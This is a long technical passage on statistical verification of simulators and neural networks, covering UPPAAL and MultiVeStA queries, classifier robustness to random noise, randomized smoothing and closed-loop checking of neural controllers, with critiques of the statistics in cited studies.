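To test the threshold instead, she can add a comparison to the query, and UPPAAL then runs Wald's sequential test. The indifference region extends on both sides of the number in the query, by amounts that she sets among the statistical parameters in UPPAAL's *Options Menu*. If 0.02 is a hard limit, she can write

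`Pr[<=10](<> Car.Crashed) <= 0.015`

and set both deviations to 0.005, so that the region runs from 0.01 to 0.02.

The slow-down rule needs nested time windows, so it has to be written in UPPAAL's MITL form. That form has no syntax for setting the number of runs, and according to UPPAAL's *Changelog*, these queries have used the sequential procedure since 2023. To keep a fixed number of runs, the engineer can add the rule's monitoring automaton to the model and query its "violated" state in the usual form.

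For a mean, such as the average stopping distance, UPPAAL uses a t-interval even with a fixed number of runs. To get a sound bound, the engineer would have to export the individual distances and compute it herself.

### The same query through an adapter

MultiVeStA leaves the simulator as it is. Pangallo, Giachini and Vandin (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking of NetLogo Models*, explain that the engineer writes a small adapter with three operations. For the braking simulator they would be:

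- `reset(seed)` starts a new run and seeds its random numbers,
- `next` advances the simulation by one step, here a tenth of a second, and
- `eval("crashed")` returns 1 if the car has hit the obstacle and 0 otherwise.

The adapter also has to report the number of steps so far. After a crash or a stop, `next` should only advance this counter, so that every run reaches step 100. The query is a short recursive program in MultiVeStA's language, MultiQuaTEx:

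```
crashedAt(t) = if (s.eval("steps") == t)
               then s.eval("crashed")
               else next(crashedAt(t)) fi ;
eval autoIR(E[ crashedAt(t) ], t, 100, 1, 100) ;
```

The last line estimates the mean of "crashed" at step 100, which is the collision probability. The three numbers are the first step, the increment and the last step. Changing them to 10, 10 and 100 would give the probability of a crash by the end of each second, from the same runs.

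The user also gives MultiVeStA α and δ, where δ is the largest acceptable full width of the interval. UPPAAL's ε is half the width, so entering the same number in both tools makes MultiVeStA perform about four times as many runs. Other tools also use δ differently. In UPPAAL, it sets the indifference region, and in PRISM it is an error probability for one method and an indifference region for another.

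MultiVeStA performs a first batch of runs, 20 by default, and computes a t-interval. It adds batches until the interval is no wider than δ, the width the engineer chose. The default batch size is dangerous for estimating a failure probability. A controller that crashes with probability 0.012 completes 20 runs without a crash 79% of the time. The interval then has zero width, so MultiVeStA stops and reports a crash probability of exactly 0, however small δ is.

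She should therefore set the first batch to the number of runs she has planned, such as 1,000, and choose a large δ, such as 0.1. With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the t-interval for a probability is never wider than about 0.062, so the analysis always stops at the first check and the number of runs doesn't depend on the results. She can then recover the 12 crashes from the reported mean of 0.012 and compute the Clopper-Pearson bound separately.

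### Seeds and parallel runs

An adapter can break the independence of runs without any visible error. Suppose it passes the seed to the road and traffic simulation, but the sensor model always starts from its own fixed seed. Every run then has the same sequence of sensor noise, so the estimate applies only to that sequence, and adding more runs doesn't change this.

State left over from an earlier run causes similar trouble. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier adapter for Mesa, a Python library for simulating populations of interacting agents. That adapter could not create a new model for each run, so users might have to find and clear every internal data structure themselves. The updated adapter, for Mesa 3, creates a new model each time. An engineer with a Python simulator can start from this version or from the older *Replicability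 material for Statistical Model Checking of python Agent-based models* (2024), which may need changes to work with current versions of Mesa. If a controller has memory, that memory must also be empty when each run begins.

For parallel runs, MultiVeStA starts several servers, each with its own adapter and copy of the simulator. Pangallo and colleagues report that automating the analysis of a large macroeconomic model cut the time from days to hours, and slides by Vandin (2021) put the times at about 15 days and 15 hours. UPPAAL has supported distributed runs since 2011. When it switched from the Hoeffding bound to Clopper-Pearson in 2013, the distributed version kept the Hoeffding bound, so the same query could use either method depending on how the user launched it.

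Fixing the seed does not guarantee that a run can be repeated exactly, particularly if it includes a language model. Recording the seeds and the tool's version is still worthwhile. UPPAAL 4.1.6 introduced a bug in its random number generator that the next version fixed a month later, so results from that month are suspect.

### A simulation with a language model inside

Blando and colleagues used MultiVeStA to measure what happens when a language model makes some of the decisions in a simulation. They used Schelling's segregation model, in which agents of two groups live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The grid was 20 by 20 with 80% of its cells occupied, which gives about 320 agents. One agent passed descriptions of its neighbours to a language model, which had to count them as similar or different by calling one of two functions. The others used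 the ordinary rule.

The researchers first tested four sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on short messages, such as "The sky is beautiful", which an agent that likes blue should count as similar. The 0.8-billion-parameter version often called the wrong function, and the 2-billion version got stuck when it had to classify three neighbours at once. The 4-billion and 9-billion versions each passed all 24 checks. But these were eight cases repeated three times with output randomness set to zero, so the repetitions added little evidence. The simulation was also harder than the test, since an agent can have up to eight neighbours.

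The main analysis estimated the share of satisfied agents at each of 60 steps, with 95% confidence intervals at most 0.1 wide. Each version of the simulation needed 20 runs. These took about 2 seconds in total for the original and 8,917 seconds (nearly two and a half hours) for the version with the language model, almost all of it on 1,220 calls to the model. In both versions, the share rose from about 0.65 to about 1, and the two did not differ significantly at any step in t-tests.

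MultiVeStA's first batch is 20 runs by default, so both analyses evidently stopped at the first check. A 95% interval from 20 runs is at most 0.1 wide only if the standard deviation between runs is at most 0.107. That is plausible for an average over 320 agents, and such averages often follow a bell curve closely enough for a t-interval to work well. Repeated checking also does little harm if the analysis almost always stops at the first check.

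The rule can also improve on choosing the number of runs by habit. Pangallo and colleagues applied it to a simulation of a Native American population between 800 and 1350, for which earlier researchers had used 15 runs. MultiVeStA stopped at about 20 runs for the stable periods but took 100 to 600 for the years 1050 to 1150. With 15 runs, the intervals for those years were so wide that they contained the historical population. More runs narrowed the intervals enough to exclude it, which showed that the simulation did not match the record.

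Twenty runs justify much weaker conclusions when the outcomes are nearly all the same. In the segregation model, almost every agent is satisfied by the end. If the share were exactly 1 in all 20 runs, the t-interval would have zero width, but a sound 95% interval for the mean would extend from 0.70 to 1. The one-sided bound for 20 runs without a failure would still allow up to 14% of runs to end differently. Hoeffding's inequality would require 738 runs to guarantee a width of 0.1, which would take almost four days with the language model on the same machine. The 95% confidence level also applies to each step separately, so even if every interval had exactly 95% coverage, three of the 60 would miss the true value on average.

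The comparison between the two versions is even weaker. One agent out of 320 can directly change the share of satisfied agents by only 0.003, far less than the permitted width of the intervals, so the t-tests could easily have missed an agent that often misjudged its neighbours. The ordinary rule gives the right answer for all 1,220 calls, so comparing the language model's counts with those answers would measure its error rate directly.

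## Measuring how robust a classifier is to random perturbation

Suppose the braking car also has a classifier, a network that labels each camera image "obstacle" or "clear". Sensor noise alters every image slightly, and the engineer wants to know how often the noise changes the label. A run is now a single pass through the network, and the property is that the label stays the same. The earlier methods for estimating and testing a failure probability still work, but the engineer first has to decide whether the image is fixed or random.

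### Local and global robustness

Local probabilistic robustness concerns one image x. If f is the classifier and Z is random noise, it is

r(x) = Pr(f(x + Z) = f(x)).

The engineer estimates r(x) by adding n independent noise patterns to x and counting the noisy copies that the classifier labels differently from x. The Clopper-Pearson method then bounds the failure probability p(x) = 1 − r(x). If none of 10,000 copies changes label, p(x) is at most 0.0003 with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to this image and this kind of noise.

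Global probabilistic robustness is the average of r(x) over images from the input distribution. Each trial draws a new image and a new noise pattern, and one noisy copy per image is enough. If the label changes in 600 of 10,000 such trials, the global failure probability is at most about 6.4%, with 95% confidence.

Making many copies of a few images breaks the independence of the trials. Suppose that 1% of images always fail and the rest never do. An engineer who makes 100 copies each of 100 random images has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of picking none of the images that fail. She would then see no failures in 10,000 copies and report an upper bound of 0.0003 on the failure rate, when the true rate is 0.01.

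A global failure probability of 1% could also mean that every image fails 1% of the time. To separate the two cases, some researchers report the share of images whose p(x) is at most a tolerance κ.

### Sampling methods since 2020

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta et al., 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that tests whether p(x) is below a threshold. PROVERO starts with hypotheses far from the threshold, which take few samples to test, and moves closer only if those tests are inconclusive. Like Wald's sequential test, it finishes quickly when p(x) is far from the threshold. The permitted error covers all the tests together.

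Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 38 networks with 3,000 to 50 million hidden units. They compared it with ERAN, a worst-case verifier, at 11 perturbation sizes. In similar running times, PROVERO gave bounds at every size, while ERAN was inconclusive at the larger ones. The two tools check different properties, since ERAN is designed to prove that no failure exists and PROVERO allows a few.

Estimating very small failure probabilities still takes many samples. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) tries to reduce the number by recording the network's highest confidence in any wrong label for each noisy copy, rather than only whether the network misclassified it. The method fits a normal distribution to these values and calculates how much of it lies above the confidence at which the network would output a wrong label. If the values are not normally distributed, a Box-Cox transformation, which raises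 them to a suitable power, may make them so, and the Anderson-Darling test checks the result. In one example, the critical level was 3.71 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a robustness of just under 99.99%.

That figure is an extrapolation. A normality test on 1,000 copies mainly checks the middle of the distribution, and 90% of such samples would contain no failures from a separate cluster with probability 1 in 10,000. For noise that alters characters in a text, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports estimates of 94.44% and 93.94%, compared with exact values of 94.61% and 93.84%. The estimates are close, but the failure rates were about 6%, where simple counting also works well. The comparison does not test the method on rare failures, which are the reason for using it.

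*Bounding the Black Box* accepts that there is no formal assurance unless the distribution is verified to be normal. It suggests switching to another kind of perturbation for which normality usually holds, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. But the result then describes robustness to word replacement, so the engineer still doesn't know how the classifier handles typing errors.

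Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, return to exact binomial calculations. They object that a score based on a tolerance κ rises when its author chooses a larger κ. Their own measure, "Tower robustness", is the global average, except that the noisy copy must get the correct label rather than keep its original one. They first test for each image whether p(x) is at most κ, with error probability α. If a share s of the images passes, they bound the global robustness from below by

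(1 − κ)(s − α)/(1 + α).

The first factor accounts for how often an image that truly meets the tolerance gets the correct label, which is at least 1 − κ of the time. The rest allows for wrong verdicts. With the paper's default of 0.1 for both κ and α, the bound cannot exceed 0.74 even if every image passes, so a developer who wants a better score has to use stricter values.

Mu and Lim tested six training methods on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and allowed each colour value to change by up to 8/255 of its range. A classifier trained on the worst share of random perturbations had the best lower bound, just over 90.6%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents this approach as a balance between average and worst-case performance. Standard adversarial training, which uses deliberately harmful perturbations, came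 second at slightly above 80%.

These bounds treat s as known, although it is an estimate from 10,000 images. The missing margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points by Hoeffding's inequality, too little to change the ranking of the top two. A simpler design is to classify one noisy copy of each test image and apply Clopper-Pearson to the 10,000 results. The tests on single images are worth running if the engineer also wants to know which images are fragile.

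Mu and Lim also warn against the Agresti-Coull interval, an approximation that an earlier tool used. The warning is reasonable, but they misread the interval in their example. With 2 failures in 30 copies and κ = 0.01, the interval's lower end is 0.0153. They treat this as a false finding that the image is robust, but a lower end above κ is evidence that p(x) is too high. The exact test leads to the same conclusion, since the probability of two or more failures would be only 3.6% if p(x) were 0.01.

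### Random noise and chosen perturbations

None of these methods measures how the classifier responds to an attacker who chooses the perturbation. The difference between random and chosen perturbations is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, in which a flat boundary separates the two labels. If an image lies 5σ from the boundary, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value, the noise moves the image across only when its component towards the boundary exceeds 5σ. This component is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so the probability of crossing is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about 3 in 10 million.

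An attacker who knows the boundary can reach it with a perturbation of length 5, and a slightly longer one in the same direction changes the label. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, random noise has a typical length of √3,072, or about 55. The noise is eleven times as long as the attack but almost never changes the label, because it is spread over 3,072 directions and only one of them affects the label. If the boundary depends equally on all the values, the attack changes each by 0.09 standard deviations and is much harder to see than the noise.

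An engineer who tests 100,000 noisy copies of this image has a 97% chance of seeing no failure. If she then concludes that noise rarely changes the label, she is correct. For a linear classifier, she could also calculate the distance to the boundary from p(x), but the boundaries of real networks curve, and a network with the same p(x) may misclassify an input much closer to the image.

### Randomized smoothing

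Randomized smoothing obtains a worst-case guarantee from random samples by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier g gives an image the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of it, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the most frequent label has probability at least q, and q is above one half, then g gives the same label to every image within a distance of

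R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q).

Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q, and distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between images.

An attacker who moves the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. This can lower the probability of the leading label, but only by a limited amount. Of all classifiers that give the label with probability q before the move, the one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, at distance σ · Φ⁻¹(q). For that classifier, the label's probability after the move is

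Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − d/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Every other classifier loses less, so the radius holds for a network of any shape.

The engineer doesn't know the true probability of the leading label, so she uses a lower confidence bound for q:

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies and note the most frequent label.
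2. Classify n fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute the one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound q.
4. If q is above one half, report the radius R. Otherwise, give no answer.

The copies in step 2 have to be fresh for the same reason as in the search for bad schedulers.

If all 100,000 fresh copies agree and the permitted error is 0.001, then q = 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993 and R is about 3.8σ. If a million copies all agreed, R would increase only to 4.35σ. If 99% of the 100,000 copies agree, R is 2.29σ. Smoothing does not move the boundary of the linear classifier above, so the certified radius of 3.8σ is about three quarters of the true distance of 5σ.

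The guarantee applies only to g. The original network may still misclassify inputs in regions near the image that are too small to change the majority vote. To benefit from the guarantee, the car would have to use g and classify many noisy copies of every camera image, which is slow. Each certificate can also be wrong. At an error rate of 0.001, up to 10 of 10,000 certificates would be wrong on average.

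A larger σ gives larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of test images. If colour values range from 0 to 1, changing one colour value of one pixel by 0.5 moves the image by that distance.

### Verifiers that calculate the probability

Other methods try to calculate r(x) from the network's weights, which would remove the sampling error. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) does this for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Once the sign of every unit's input is fixed, the network is a linear function. The algorithm picks a unit, splits the problem into a positive and a negative case, and puts linear bounds on the units it has not yet split. This gives a lower and an upper bound on each case's probability.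 The algorithm adds up these bounds and keeps splitting until the totals show whether the robustness is at least 95%.

They compared BaB-prob with PROVEN, which uses linear bounds without splitting, and PV, which splits the set of inputs instead of the units. For each network, they took 30 correctly classified images and a wrong label chosen at random, and tested whether the correct label would score higher than the wrong one with probability at least 95%. The time limit was 120 seconds. The table shows the share of cases each method settled, with the better of two versions representing BaB-prob. The average times include timeouts. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

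| Classifier | Hidden layers | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2 of 256 units | 70% | 33% | 100% (0.25 s) |
| MNIST, fully connected | 10 of 1,024 units | 7% | 7% | 57% (65 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2 of 64 channels | 37% | 0% | 57% (62 s) |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 10 of 1,024 units | 50% | 43% | 100% (7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4 of 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 33% (85 s) |

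Splitting the inputs works better when a network has few inputs. On a set of aircraft networks with five inputs, PV settled 92% of cases and BaB-prob settled 48%.

In theory BaB-prob has no sampling error, but in these experiments Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probability of each case from 100,000 random samples, because the exact calculation is slow in high dimensions. They report a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the settled problems. Their formula does not account for the algorithm checking its estimates after every split and stopping when they suffice. Plain sampling would take far less computation here. If the network ranks the correct label first on all of 180 noisy copies, the robustness is at least 95% with 99.99% confidence, and 180 passes take a fraction of a second even on the largest of these networks.

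In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) bound the probability of safety without sampling error. They cut the input space into boxes and use a worst-case verifier to find boxes in which every input is safe or every input is unsafe. The probability that a Gaussian input falls in a given box is easy to calculate. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of safety, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. Random samples only guide where to cut, so an unlucky sample can slow the method down but can't make its bounds wrong.

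Li and colleagues tested small networks. Nine aircraft collision avoidance networks had five inputs and six layers of 50 units, and the analysis produced intervals 0.015 to 0.076 wide in 47 to 386 seconds. A rocket landing controller had nine inputs and five layers of 20 units. Its analysis took only 13 to 34 seconds, but the intervals were 0.08 to 0.65 wide. By Hoeffding's formula, 47 random samples give an interval as narrow as the widest of these with 99.99% confidence, and about 85,000 samples match the narrowest aircraft result. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case the computation still grows steeply with the number of inputs.

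Calculation should have the greatest advantage over sampling for very rare failures, where sampling needs millions of runs, but intervals more than a percentage point wide are far too wide to estimate such small probabilities. For larger networks, sampling remains the only practical option. Wang and Tsiotras had to leave out competition networks that did not fit in their graphics card's memory or contained unsupported layer types. A verifier also needs the network's weights and a mathematical description of the noise, so it cannot analyse a classifier that the engineer can only query, or a disturbance such as simulated rain that exists only as a program.

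### Describing safe regions with tolerance limits

Sometimes the engineer wants to know which inputs are safe. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) presents RF-ProVe, a method that uses Wilks's result on order statistics to describe the safe inputs as a list of boxes. RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random inputs and trains many shallow decision trees on them. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and the method keeps those that contain only safe examples. It then draws new inputs from each box and discards the box if any of them is unsafe. For 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of a box is safe, it needs 1,379 safe inputs in a row, a number given by the same formula as for runs without a failure.

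On the hardest control task, in which an aircraft has to rejoin a formation, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the safe region with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, and 0.3% of the covered volume was unsafe. A method that proves its boxes safe covered 79% with 1,002 boxes in 656 seconds. Without the new samples, 3.4% of RF-ProVe's covered volume was unsafe.

The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately. To be 99.9% confident about 1,024 boxes together, the method would need 2,761 samples in each. The method skips the new samples when a box already contains enough safe training examples, which is unsound because the tree used those examples' labels to place the box around them. Marzari and colleagues did not try image classifiers, because an engineer would learn little from a box defined by thousands of pixel values.

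Tolerance limits can also speed up a worst-case verifier. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, replace the verifier's conservative range for each unit with the smallest and largest values in a random sample. In a toy network whose output has a true minimum of −33, the usual lower bound was −42 and the new one was −34.4. They used 10,000 samples here, though their formula requires about 24,000 per unit at the stated confidence.

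The basic guarantee covers only a chosen share of the perturbations, such as 99.9%, and does not limit how badly the rest can violate the bound. An extension covers all perturbations by estimating how far the true extremes lie beyond the sampled ones. This estimate assumes a particular shape for the tail of the distribution, so it has the same weakness as RoMA's assumption of a normal distribution.

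### Probabilistic robustness as a safety target

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli argue that worst-case verification is too coarse, because it treats a region with one harmful input the same as a region with a large unsafe area. An engineer concerned with sensor noise needs to distinguish these cases, and can use p(x) to do so. Mu and Lim add that the share of images with no harmful perturbation has a low theoretical upper limit, so even a good classifier scores badly on it. Engineers can also measure probabilistic robustness on large networks.

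The main objection is that a low p(x) does not show that a classifier can withstand an attacker. If someone might put on an obstacle a sticker designed to fool the classifier, the engineer needs a worst-case proof, a smoothed classifier or at least a serious attempt to attack the system.

Even without an attacker, the noise has to resemble the distortions that will occur in the camera's images. Most of these experiments change each pixel independently. Fog, glare and dirt on the lens change many neighbouring pixels together, so they can move an image much further in the few directions that affect its classification. A classifier that withstands independent noise may therefore fail in fog, and detecting this would require sampling foggy images.

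The tolerance should also depend on how many images the classifier processes. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. At the 95% robustness that Wang and Tsiotras tested for, noise could change 5,400 labels an hour. The bound of 0.0003 from 10,000 clean copies, if it held for every image, would still allow 32 an hour. At the linear classifier's rate of 3 in 10 million, about one label would change every 32 hours. A single wrong label may not cause a collision, though, because the controller receives another image a thirtieth of a second later.

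## Checking a neural controller in closed loop

A controller's mistakes change its later inputs. If the network brakes too late, at the next step the car is closer to the obstacle and moving faster than it should be. Engineers call a system closed-loop when its outputs feed back into its later inputs. Most work on verifying neural networks considers only single calls to the network, as Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues note in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023).

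The network's error rate on single inputs does not determine the failure probability p. Suppose the network gives a bad command for one input in 1,000 on a test set, and a braking run takes 100 commands. If the errors are independent and each one causes a collision, then p = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. If a collision takes three bad commands in a row, p is about one in ten million. Both figures assume independent errors, which is unrealistic because one bad command leads to unfamiliar situations in which another is more likely. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives an example from Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice with holes in it. A policy can agree with an expert in every position but one and still do badly, if that mistake leads into a hole.

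### From simulator to verdict

To find p, the engineer has to run the whole loop:

1. Freeze the network's weights, and clear any memory it has before each run.
2. Write down the distribution of starting states and disturbances, such as the starting speed, the road's grip and the sensor noise.
3. Choose a scheduler for any other driver whose behaviour has no probabilities, or list several and check each.
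4. Fix the property, the time limit, the statistical method and the number of runs.
5. Draw a starting state. At each step, the simulator computes the sensor readings, the network turns them into a command, and the simulator moves the car forward. Repeat until the car stops or crashes, or time runs out.
6. Count the runs that the monitor reports as violations, compute the bound and compare it with the requirement.

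The braking controller had 12 collisions in 1,000 runs, which gives a one-sided upper bound of 0.0194 on the collision probability. If the simulation software fails during a run, the engineer should count that run as a violation rather than drop it.

### Deep statistical model checking

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) applies this procedure to a Markov decision process, with a neural network as the scheduler. Whenever there is a choice of actions, the simulator passes the current state to the network and takes the action it returns. If the state does not allow that action, the run enters a "stalled" state.

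*Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) added a large study of how the method scales. The test problem was Racetrack, in which a vehicle on a grid must reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step, the network picks one of nine accelerations. The acceleration fails with probability 20%, as if the road were slippery, and the vehicle then keeps its old velocity. The networks were small, with 15 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units. The modes tool estimated the probability of a crash, or of reaching the goal, from every cell of a map, with the vehicle starting at rest. The target precision was 0.01 at 95% confidence.

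On the smallest of three maps, the best network's crash probability was mostly below 0.1. On the two larger maps it was above 0.5 across significant areas. The cell-by-cell results also revealed problems that the training statistics had hidden:

- On one large map, 20,000 extra training episodes slightly raised the average reward and the overall probability of reaching the goal. But in an area near the start, the probability of reaching the goal fell below 0.25.
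- On a ring-shaped map, a network trained only from the starting line had found the lower route first and never learned to drive in the upper part. Training from random positions fixed this.
- When the accelerations failed 50% of the time instead of 20%, the network matched the best possible policy only near the goal line. An exact model checker supplied the optimum, so the shortfall was not simply due to the harder road.

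The training reward is a poor substitute for the property being checked. Gros and colleagues gave 100 points for reaching the goal and subtracted 20 to 50 for a crash. With a larger penalty, the networks learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with a smaller one they learned to crash quickly. The probability of reaching the goal is a better measure than the probability of never crashing, because a vehicle that stands still also never crashes.

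The method scaled well. Gros and colleagues split each cell of one map into smaller cells until the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per starting cell hardly changed, and the time per cell grew roughly linearly with the size of the map. Half-trained networks took the longest to analyse because their runs ended in a mix of crashes and successes, while nearly all runs of a very bad or very good network ended the same way.

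This pattern means that modes used the results to determine when to stop, which can invalidate a confidence level. The 95% confidence level also applies to each cell separately, so on a map with 500 cells, about 25 estimates could be off by more than 0.01. Neither problem undermines the main findings, which concern differences of 0.1 or more over whole areas.

A more serious limitation is that the method needs an executable formal model, as Mazouni and colleagues point out. The Racetrack networks also received the vehicle's exact position and speed. To check a network that works from camera images, the engineer would need a way to turn each model state into an image, which Gros and colleagues left to future work.

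### Three controllers in Simulink

An engineer who already has a simulator does not need a formal model. In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) tested three neural controllers in Simulink. They drew the starting state or target signal at random and checked whether the probability of satisfying a signal temporal logic formula exceeded a threshold. The table gives the range of average sample sizes over all their settings, with permitted error probabilities of 1% and 5%.

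| System | Hidden layers | Property | Average runs per test | Longest average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | 25 and 15 units | Reaches the hilltop in time | 2.2 to 160 | 0.2 s |
| Two-legged robot | 2 of 400 units | Walks a set distance in 5 s without falling, tilting or straying | 6.5 to 160 | 0.55 s |
| Magnetic levitation | 7 of 5 units | Keeps the total position error below a limit for 5 s | 2.5 to 330 | 55 s |

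The robot's network was too large for Verisig, a worst-case verifier for neural controllers. Sampling needed few runs because most of the thresholds were far from the true probabilities. Zarei and colleagues repeated every test 100 times, and at least 92 of the verdicts agreed in each setting. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with the correct verdicts, which they did not know.

Their stopping rule is also unsound. It recomputes a Clopper-Pearson error level as runs come in and stops once this is below the permitted error. Suppose that the threshold is 0.5, the permitted error is 5%, and the true probability is just above 0.5. If the rule checks after every run, it stops with the wrong verdict

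- at run 5 if every run has failed (probability 3.1%), or
- at run 8 if exactly one has succeeded (2.0%).

These already exceed 5%, and later stopping points add more. As the true probability approaches 0.5, the chance of a wrong verdict approaches one half. Their theorem, which bounds that chance at 5% for every true probability other than the threshold, is therefore false for this rule. A confidence sequence would keep the chance of a wrong verdict to at most 5%.

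### Reusing runs of single road pieces

Each new route normally needs a new batch of simulations, even if all its pieces have been simulated before. In their October 2026 study of a driving network in MetaDrive, Pomalapally and colleagues tried to avoid this by simulating four road pieces separately (a straight road, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout) and combining the results to estimate four properties on seven routes. They built the method into VerifAI, a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, and described the roads in Scenic, a programming language for scenes with random elements.

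In one example, a car drives along a straight road and then through an intersection, and the property is that the car is never slow for more than three consecutive steps. The car may have been slow for the last two steps of the straight road. The method therefore records how often the property's automaton is in each of its states at the end of the straight road. It then evaluates the intersection runs with the automaton starting in each of those states and averages the results, weighted by those frequencies.

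The car's own state needs a correction too, because cars enter the intersection differently after a straight road than in the separate simulations. Suppose that half of the separate runs enter at 10 metres per second and half at 15, and that 90% of the slower and 60% of the faster ones satisfy the property. The plain average is 75%. If only 20% of cars coming off the straight road are slow, each slow run should have weight 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and each fast run 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The weighted average is then

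0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.66,

which is correct for the combined route. This is importance sampling. It works only if the separate runs include every kind of entry that occurs on the combined route, since no weight can make up for a missing case. It also requires the controller to act on the current state alone. If the network remembers the straight road, a run that started at the intersection is not a valid substitute.

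In practice, speeds and positions are continuous and nobody knows the two distributions. Pomalapally and colleagues estimate them with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each observed state and adds the curves up. Each weight is then a ratio of two estimates, and errors in the weights bias the result. The bias disappears as the number of runs approaches infinity, but there is no bound on it for 1,000 runs. The Clopper-Pearson interval does not apply either, because a weighted sum is not a count of independent yes-or-no results. The composed estimates therefore have no confidence interval.

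With 1,000 runs per piece, the composed estimates differed from those of 1,000 whole-route runs by an average of 0.039 over the 28 combinations of route and property. The largest difference was 0.116, for the property that the car eventually steers sharply for three consecutive steps. On a straight road followed by the other three pieces in random order, whole-route simulation put its probability at 0.310 and composition put it at 0.426. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute this to cars leaving one piece in different states from those in which the next piece's runs begin.

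They also gave both methods 15 minutes. Composition produced 14.6 times as many runs on average, and its mean deviation was 0.029, compared with 0.039 for whole routes. But each of the four pieces got its own 15 minutes, so composition could use four times as much computing. With equal computing, the deviations were 0.038 for composition and 0.039 for whole routes.

Even the figure of 0.029 understates composition's error, because it measures the distance to composition's own estimate from 1,000 runs per piece, which may itself be biased. Whole-route simulation doesn't have this bias, so its 1,000-run estimates are a fairer reference for both methods. Measured against those estimates, both methods have a mean deviation of 0.039 after 15 minutes in the published results. Nearly half of whole-route simulation's total deviation comes from two cases with only 20 runs each. Without those cases,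 whole-route simulation has a mean deviation of 0.022 and composition 0.038.

Composition is therefore useful for a quick first look at many routes, especially those that are slow to simulate. If a route is important enough to need a verdict, the engineer should simulate the whole route.

### Dividing the car into components

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into components instead of dividing the road, and keeps a sound bound. Each component has a contract, which states what the component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. The evidence for a contract can be a set of simulations, a proof that the Lean proof checker accepts, or the user's explicit assumption. For simulations, the tool fixes the number of runs in advance and computes a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound.

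One of Vin and colleagues' two examples is an emergency braking system that takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate whatever the camera reports. The team proved this in Lean. The proof covers 35% of the scenes, which need no simulation, so the whole testing budget can go to the other 65%.

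The tool adds up the failure probabilities of the parts and multiplies the confidence levels. With eight hours of simulation, it gave a lower bound of 94.59% on the probability that the car keeps its distance, at 99.8% confidence. Testing the whole system for the same time gave a bound of 91.55%. In the other example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the proofs covered 53% of scenes and raised the bound from 99.61% to 99.81%.

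The drone's failure bound fell from 0.39% to 0.19%, about as expected when the same budget covers 1/0.47, or 2.1, times as many scenes. For the car this factor is only 1.5, yet 15 minutes with the proofs gave a better bound than eight hours without them, so the two car analyses must have recorded different failure rates. Either the combined contract is easier to satisfy than the one the whole-system tests checked, or those tests failed in scenes that the proof treats as safe.

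These gains depend on assumptions that no simulation checked. If the radar is less accurate than its manufacturer promises, the proof still passes Lean's check, but the bound is wrong.

### Conformal prediction on robustness values

Counting collisions ignores how close the other runs came to one. Conformal prediction uses each run's robustness value, here the smallest gap in metres. It finds a gap that the next run will keep with a chosen probability:

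1. Choose the permitted probability of a miss, δ, and simulate n calibration runs.
2. Sort their robustness values from lowest to highest.
3. Report the value at rank k, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.

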